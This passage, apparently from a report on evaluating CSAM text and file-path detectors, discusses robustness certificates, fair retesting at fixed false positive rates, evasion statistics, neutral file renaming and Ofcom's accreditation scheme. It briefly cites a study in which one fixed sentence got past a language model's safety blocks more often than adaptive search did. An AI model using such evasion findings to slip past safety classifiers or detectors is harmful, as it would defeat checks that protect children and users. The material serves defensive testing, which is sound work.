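where p is the chance of deleting each word and v is a cautious estimate of the winning class's share of the vote. Even a unanimous vote (v = 1) guarantees only three edits when p is 0.8. Deleting 80% of the words in an email of 228 words, the average in their spam data, leaves about 46. In the invented path /disk2/velmo/trask/zorbex_04.jpg, all three telling words would disappear from about half the copies (0.8^3 = 0.51), and the vote might well be "harmless" before anyone had edited the name.

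Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, vary the deletion rate with the length of the text, which raised the average guarantee by more than 50%, with the largest gains on long texts. The computation needed is another obstacle. Smoothing takes about 2,000 model runs per input, according to Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*. Their faster version needs one run to produce the guarantee, but it limits only the average rate of wrong guarantees over inputs that resemble its calibration data. Text from a new group of offenders with its own naming habits might not resemble that data.

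No certificate of this kind covers a file renamed outright. Changing "zorbex" to "beach" takes six edits, which is beyond a guarantee for two. A larger guarantee would cause false alarms. The name of the sport "zorbing" is three edits from "zorbex", so a detector guaranteed to flag "zorbex" after any three edits would have to flag "zorbing" as well. A guarantee large enough to cover complete renaming would force the detector to flag almost every short name, including "beach".

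### Retesting at the same false positive rate

A builder who compares only recall before and after a change can mistake a lower threshold for a better detector. Retraining may raise all of a detector's scores, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold. The table shows a hypothetical case.

| Detector | Threshold | Recall on disguised texts | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 60% | 1% |
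| Retrained | 0.50 | 75% | 4% |
| Original | 0.30 | 75% | 4% |
| Retrained | 0.70 | 60% | 1% |

Retraining did not improve recall at a false positive rate of 1%, where the original and retrained detectors both catch 60%. At the usual threshold of 0.50, the retrained detector's recall is 15 points higher, but the third row shows that the original could have matched it with a threshold of 0.30.

Górski and colleagues changed a classifier's results by resetting its thresholds, without changing the model. They first set the thresholds using a collection of harmful requests that contained almost no harmless text. The average F1 on that collection was 0.70, but the classifier flagged every harmless text in another dataset. After they reset the thresholds with harmless texts included, it flagged 5.5% of the harmless texts, and the F1 on harmful requests fell to 0.50.

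The lookup table for look-alike characters does undo the disguise, but the 2% evasion rate comes from a default threshold that few operators could use. At that threshold, Creanga and Dinu's detector labelled 76% of human-written academic abstracts as machine-written. When the threshold was strict enough to remove those false alarms, the detector caught 1.2% of machine-written texts.

A fair retest needs fresh edits as well as a fixed false positive rate:

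1. Choose an acceptable false positive rate and find the threshold at which the original detector meets it.
2. Find the strengthened detector's threshold for the same rate, and confirm both rates on harmless texts that played no part in choosing the thresholds.
3. Let the evader make new edits against the strengthened detector, with the same edit budget and number of attempts as before.
4. Compare each detector's recall on the readable edits made against it.

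Suppose the original detector catches 60% of the edits made against it, and the strengthened one catches 85% of those same edits but only 65% of new edits made against it. Detection has improved by five percentage points against an evader who adapts. The other 20 points of the 25-point gain on the old edits appear only because the test was reused.

Le and colleagues' results show that testing a strengthened detector only on the edits it was built to resist can be misleading. They built a detector that represents words by their sound, to defend against ANTHRO's sound-alike spellings. On toxic comments, attacks using those spellings succeeded 14% of the time against this detector and 72% of the time against ordinary BERT. When the attack could also use TextBugger's edits, it succeeded 86% of the time against the sound-based detector and 82% of the time against BERT.

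The harmless sample should include texts that a repair is most likely to damage, such as unusual spellings, part numbers and names in other languages. For social media, it should also include harmless uses of look-alike characters, which *Data interference* describes as widespread there. One convenient sample is not enough. Baszta's false-positive rate was 5.5% on data similar to its training set, but 36% on a machine-translated collection of prompts at the same thresholds.

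Testers should report the false positive rate for each group, because a serious problem in a small group may barely change the overall rate. If 2% of harmless names are in Cyrillic and a repair raises their false positive rate from 1% to 20%, the overall rate rises by less than 0.4 percentage points. Each group also needs enough names for a reliable estimate. Finding no false positives among 300 harmless names shows only that the rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is probably below 0.1% takes about 3,000 names with none.

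## What a robustness result does and does not show

Even a careful retest measures a detector's recall only for particular edits by one kind of evader, at one threshold. Published claims often go further. Pereira and colleagues write that their best detector is "robust against offenders actively trying to evade detection", although their simulated evaders never saw the detector's verdicts. A tester can fairly claim more or less depending on whether the attack succeeded and how closely the simulated evader resembles the people the detector will face.

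### When an attack succeeds and when it fails

A single edited text that gets past the detector, and that its intended readers still understand, is enough to prove that the detector has a weakness, however many other attempts fail. But it doesn't show how common such texts are or how hard they are to find. If a program needs 50,000 queries to find one working disguise, few offenders would discover that disguise alone, although any of them could copy it.

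A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the attack itself may have been poor. Li and colleagues, for example, found that one fixed sentence got past more of GPT-6 Astra's blocks than an adaptive search did. A tester who ran only the search would have underestimated how many blocks could be bypassed.

Recall under the strongest attack tried so far is an upper limit on worst-case recall. If random edits leave recall at 87% and targeted edits cut it to 60%, worst-case recall is at most 60%, and another attack may reduce recall further. Robustness certificates avoid this problem, but not for renamed files.

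### No evasions in 300 attempts

Suppose a tester submits 300 edited texts and the detector flags all of them. If 1% of such texts could get through, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. With a higher evasion rate the chance would be lower still. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. After n attempts with no evasions, the limit is

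1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large.

This formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If the tester made the 300 texts by editing 30 originals in ten ways each, and the ten versions of an original usually pass or fail together, the test provides little more information than 30 independent attempts would. The limit is then nearly 10%. A similar problem arises if one volunteer writes all 300 texts.

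The limit also holds only for edits that come from the same source, and in the same proportions, as those in the test. Suppose 290 of the texts contain misspellings and ten contain code words. The overall limit is 1%, but the limit for code words alone is 26%, because the tester tried only ten. Forum members who use only code words could therefore evade the detector a quarter of the time, and the test result would still be consistent with that.

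Random tests are an even poorer guide to how a detector will fare against evaders who can search for a weakness. If five of the roughly 2,600 one-edit variants of a 32-character path evade the detector, a test of 300 random variants will miss all five more than half the time. An evader with a copy of the detector can try all 2,600 in seconds and find all five.

Even a true evasion rate of 1% per attempt gives little protection where attempts are easy to repeat, since 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

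### Testing against the strongest evader or the usual one

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019), a widely used guide to testing machine-learning systems, recommends testing with strong attacks. According to *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020), the guide advises testers to state a precise threat model, give the attacker full access to the defence, and adapt the attack to do as much damage as possible.

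The main argument for this approach is that nobody can predict what evaders will try. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey that summarises the guide, reports that many defences are presented as robust without having undergone common security tests, and that new attacks soon break them. A CSAM detector may stay in use for years, and a test against weak evaders would not show the operator how it handles a disguise that later spreads through a forum.

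The survey adds that a fair attacker must stay within the stated threat model. If a supplier claims robustness to two changed characters per word, replacing the whole word does not disprove the claim. But replacing a word is so easy that the claim is of little use to a buyer.

The argument for testing detectors against ordinary evaders is that most offenders don't use sophisticated methods. In the US survey by Steel and colleagues, the precautions that convicted offenders took more often than the public were mostly low-tech, such as deleting their browsing history. Their use of encryption did not differ significantly from the public's, and 18% of each group had encrypted a whole disk. A test that assumes an expert evader with full access to the detector could lead a police force to reject one that would have found a great deal of illegal material.

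Worst-case results can also be a poor way to choose between detectors. Suppose detector A has 5% recall against the strongest known attack and detector B has 2%, but A has 45% recall and B has 75% on the disguises found on recently seized disks. A police force scanning seized disks should buy B, since the difference in the worst case hardly matters.

A worst-case test shows whether a determined and well-informed person could evade the detector, which matters most to an online service whose users share methods that work. A test with ordinary disguises estimates how many illegal files the detector will flag given how people disguise them now, which a police force needs to know when planning its work. The study of medical image systems suggests that realistic estimates may be more useful than worst-case ones outside public scientific research.

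For stored files, the simplest attack may also be close to the strongest. Attacking an image classifier requires calculating small changes to many pixels, but someone hiding a file from a text detector can just give it a neutral name, which removes every telling word and takes no skill. Detectors therefore can't be expected to have high recall just because most offenders use simple methods, and any test for stored files should include neutral renaming. Searchers and people who post have less freedom to change their wording, so for them recall can be much higher in the ordinary case than in the worst case.

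### From test recall to recall in use

A detector in use meets a mixture of disguised and undisguised names. If a is the share of illegal files with disguised names, its recall is

recall in use = (1 − a) × recall on undisguised names + a × recall on disguised names

Recall in the file-path study was 0.94 on names that offenders left alone. If we assume it is 0.10 on neutral names, and 28% of offenders rename all their files neutrally, recall in use is 0.72 × 0.94 + 0.28 × 0.10, or about 0.70. If 60% do so, it is about 0.44. With these inputs, each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of offenders who rename their files lowers recall by 0.084.

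These inputs are only illustrative. The 28% is the US survey's figure for mislabelled directories and devices, not for renamed files. The 0.10 is a guess that a tester could replace with a measurement. The calculation also needs the share of files, which can differ a lot from the share of offenders:

| Assumption | Illegal files with neutral names | Recall in use |
|---|---|---|
| 28% of offenders rename a quarter of their files | 7% | 0.88 |
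| 28% rename everything | 28% | 0.70 |
| 28% rename everything and own twice as many files each as the others | 44% | 0.57 |
| 60% rename everything | 60% | 0.44 |

The figure of 0.70 cannot apply to the disks in the file-path study. Their owners had already renamed whatever they wanted to rename, yet the detector flagged 94% of the positive paths. If it caught only 10% of paths with neutral names, at most about 6% of the positive paths could have had such names, even if it caught all the rest. Either few owners had renamed their files thoroughly, or the detector catches more neutral names than the calculation assumes. The lower figures in the table are scenarios in which people rename more than those owners did.

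More offenders could start renaming all their files once they learn that police or file hosts scan names. If the share who do so rose from 28% to 60%, the detector's recall in use would fall from 0.70 to 0.44, while its test results would stay the same. The rise might be smaller among people who share files on peer-to-peer networks or have large collections to rename.

Police may still find an offender when a detector has low recall on files. If a disk has 30 illegal files and the detector catches each with a probability of 0.10, the chance of at least one correct flag is 96%, provided the names are unrelated. But in practice one person names files in similar ways, so the detector may well miss all 30. A single flag proves little on a large disk, because with a false positive rate of 0.5%, 10,000 harmless files would produce about 50 false flags.

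### Checking devices where police found files by other means

The best check on these assumptions is to run the detector on devices where investigators found illegal files without its help, for example by matching hashes or looking through the pictures. The share of those files that the detector flags is its recall on file names that offenders actually chose. The names it misses show which disguises people use in practice, without the need for simulation.

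The unedited part of the file-path study came close to such a check, because its labels described what the files contained. A check for a detector already in use would add devices that police seized after offenders could have heard of it. It should use the threshold that the police use, and it needs a few precautions:

1. Leave out devices that police seized because of a flag from the same detector, since their owners are people whose wording it recognises.
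2. Run the detector on every file path on the remaining devices, so that the check also measures false alarms.
3. Calculate recall for each device as well as for all files together.
4. Ask analysts to sort the missed names into types, such as plain numbers, ordinary words, misspellings and unfamiliar codes.

The third step matters because one large collection can dominate the total. Suppose investigators find 10,000 illegal files on 40 devices, with 6,000 of them on one device. The detector flags 98% of the files on that device and 55% of the files on each of the others. Recall over all files is 81%, but the average recall per device is 56%, which is a better estimate of recall on the next suspect's device.

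Analysts often cannot tell whether a file name is a deliberate disguise. A numbered name may have come from a camera, and an ordinary word may be a code. The detector has missed the file in either case, so the recall figure is the same, but the uncertainty does affect how to fix the detector, since a new word list won't help with names that contain only numbers.

How the files were found can also bias the result. Hash matching finds images that have already circulated, often under names that were in the detector's training data. If the detector flags 70% of hash-matched files but only 40% of those an officer found by looking, the lower figure is the better estimate for new material.

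The check also covers only people the police caught, and only files the police could read. In the survey by Steel and colleagues, 31% of respondents had used secure wiping software on a drive in connection with CSAM, and 18% had encrypted individual files. Another group, given as 12% in one place in the paper and 19% in another, had only viewed material and never stored it. An online service can run the same check on files that users reported or that matched a known hash, which would cover some people the police never investigated.

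### Warning signs while a detector is in use

Between such checks, an operator can watch for signs that wording has changed. As in the studies of search warnings, a fall in the number of flags is ambiguous, because offenders may have either left or changed their wording. A second source of finds helps to separate the two explanations, as in this hypothetical file host:

| Month | Confirmed text flags | Hash matches | Share of hash matches that the text detector also flags |
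|---|---|---|---|
| January | 900 | 1,000 | 70% |
| June, if offenders have left | 630 | 700 | 70% |
| June, if offenders have changed their wording | 630 | 1,000 | 49% |

Text flags fall by the same amount in both June rows. If offenders have left, hash matches fall too and the overlap stays at 70%. If they have changed their wording, hash matches hold steady and the overlap shrinks. The host can fill in the last column only if it also runs the text detector on files it has already blocked by hash.

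A shrinking overlap can have causes other than obfuscation. Someone may have raised the threshold, or the hash database may now include more images whose names are in a language the detector handles badly. The operator can rule out the first cause by scoring January's files again with the current settings, and the second by counting only hashes that were already in the database in January. With only 30 hash matches a month, a fall from 70% to 60% could also easily be chance.

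A rise in confirmed user reports of files or posts that the text detector let through suggests that it is missing more, particularly if the total number of reports has not changed. A service can also look for accounts that submit many small variations of a blocked text, as an adaptive evader would.

### What a report of a test should state

Readers can judge a robustness result only if they know how the tester got it. A short report can cover the essentials, as in this invented example:

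| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Detector | Version 3.2, October 2026 |
| Evader | 20 volunteers who knew that software scans names and saw only "flagged" or "passed" |
| Edits | Any new file name, with the folders unchanged |
| Validity check | Three analysts saw only the new names and understood 240 of 300 |
| Threshold | 0.85 for every result |
| False positive rate | 0.4% on 50,000 paths of family photographs, 1.9% on 10,000 paths with part numbers |
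| Attempts | Up to five per file; recall on readable names was 81% after one attempt and 52% after five |
| Worst case | 8% recall when a program gave every file and folder a neutral name |
| Not tried | Languages other than English, attacks with access to scores, codes that a group had developed together |

The supplier could then say that the detector caught 52% of still-readable disguised texts written by volunteers who had five attempts, with a false positive rate of 0.4% on family photographs. That sounds less impressive than "robust", but a buyer can compare it with another product's result.

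The entry on false positives has to identify the collection of harmless files tested, because the rate can vary widely between collections. At a threshold of 0.5, Pereira and colleagues' convolutional network flagged 24% of harmless Linux paths, eight times its rate on Windows paths. Raising the threshold to 0.85 lowered the Linux rate to 2%, which was still four times the Windows rate.

A complete report can still describe a weak test. Carlini and colleagues call the items in their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, and warn that a completely ineffective defence could probably satisfy them all. The line on what the tester did not try is the hardest to fill in honestly, since it should include attacks the tester considered but lacked the resources to run.

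Some details should be left out of the public version of a robustness result. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* advises against disclosing the attacks and their settings, except in public scientific studies. The supplier of a CSAM detector could publish the robustness figures and the type of evader tested, and share the disguises that succeeded only with buyers and regulators.

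### What Ofcom asks of suppliers

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom require an online service to use accredited technology against terrorism or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. To be accredited, a product must meet minimum standards of accuracy. Ofcom published a draft in May 2026, and the government published the final *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. The scheme covers social media, search and similar services, so it does not set a test for software that police use on seized disks.

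Ofcom's draft *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 10* (2026) defines an adversarial attack as manipulating input data to deceive the technology, and lists evasion attacks as an example. One of its objectives is that a product can "effectively respond to a wide range of adversarial attacks" while keeping its accuracy.

Suppliers would show this by answering questions and submitting evidence. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annexes 8-9* (2026) gives three example questions for this objective: how the supplier reduces the risk of circumvention, how it adapts the product to new kinds of altered input, and how the product handles advanced attacks, with documented evidence from simulations. Each answer earns five points for comprehensive evidence, one for limited evidence, and otherwise none.

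A supplier could pass without any simulated attack. The objective requires a score of 40 out of 100, or six of the 15 available points. Five points for the first answer, one for the second and none for the third would be enough. The supplier would also need 60 out of 100 for robustness as a whole, but most of the 20 example questions on robustness concern other topics, such as cybersecurity, backups and network speed. If Ofcom used exactly these questions, the one about simulated attacks would be worth 1.5 points out of 100 in the overall score. Ofcom says the questions are illustrative and may change.

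Full marks would not guarantee a particular recall under attack, because the example question sets no minimum result and does not specify the evader, the edits or the number of attempts. It asks for the procedure and results of simulations. A separate objective makes a false positive rate mandatory, but the question about attacks does not require the supplier to use the same threshold in the simulations. A buyer should therefore ask to see the evidence behind the answer.

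The draft also covers whether a product keeps working over time. Full marks for one example question require a study over an extended period, and Ofcom would prefer one lasting more than a year. Such a study could reveal that offenders have changed their wording, but only if the supplier keeps adding new cases. Recall on a fixed set of old names would stay the same however much the wording changed.

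Results from different suppliers will be hard to compare. In Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology Annex 7* (2026), the National Crime Agency suggests that testing products on the same data, including real CSAM, could build trust. The agency also wants products to adapt as offenders change their methods. Ofcom decided not to require a common dataset, partly because it could not easily check whether suppliers had run the tests honestly. Independent testing would reduce that problem, but Ofcom rejected making it mandatory, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026).

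Before requiring a particular service to use a product, Ofcom will consider whether independent compatibility testing is appropriate. An adaptive test would fit well at that stage, because Ofcom would then know which service the detector is for and whether that service's users can see when a text has failed.
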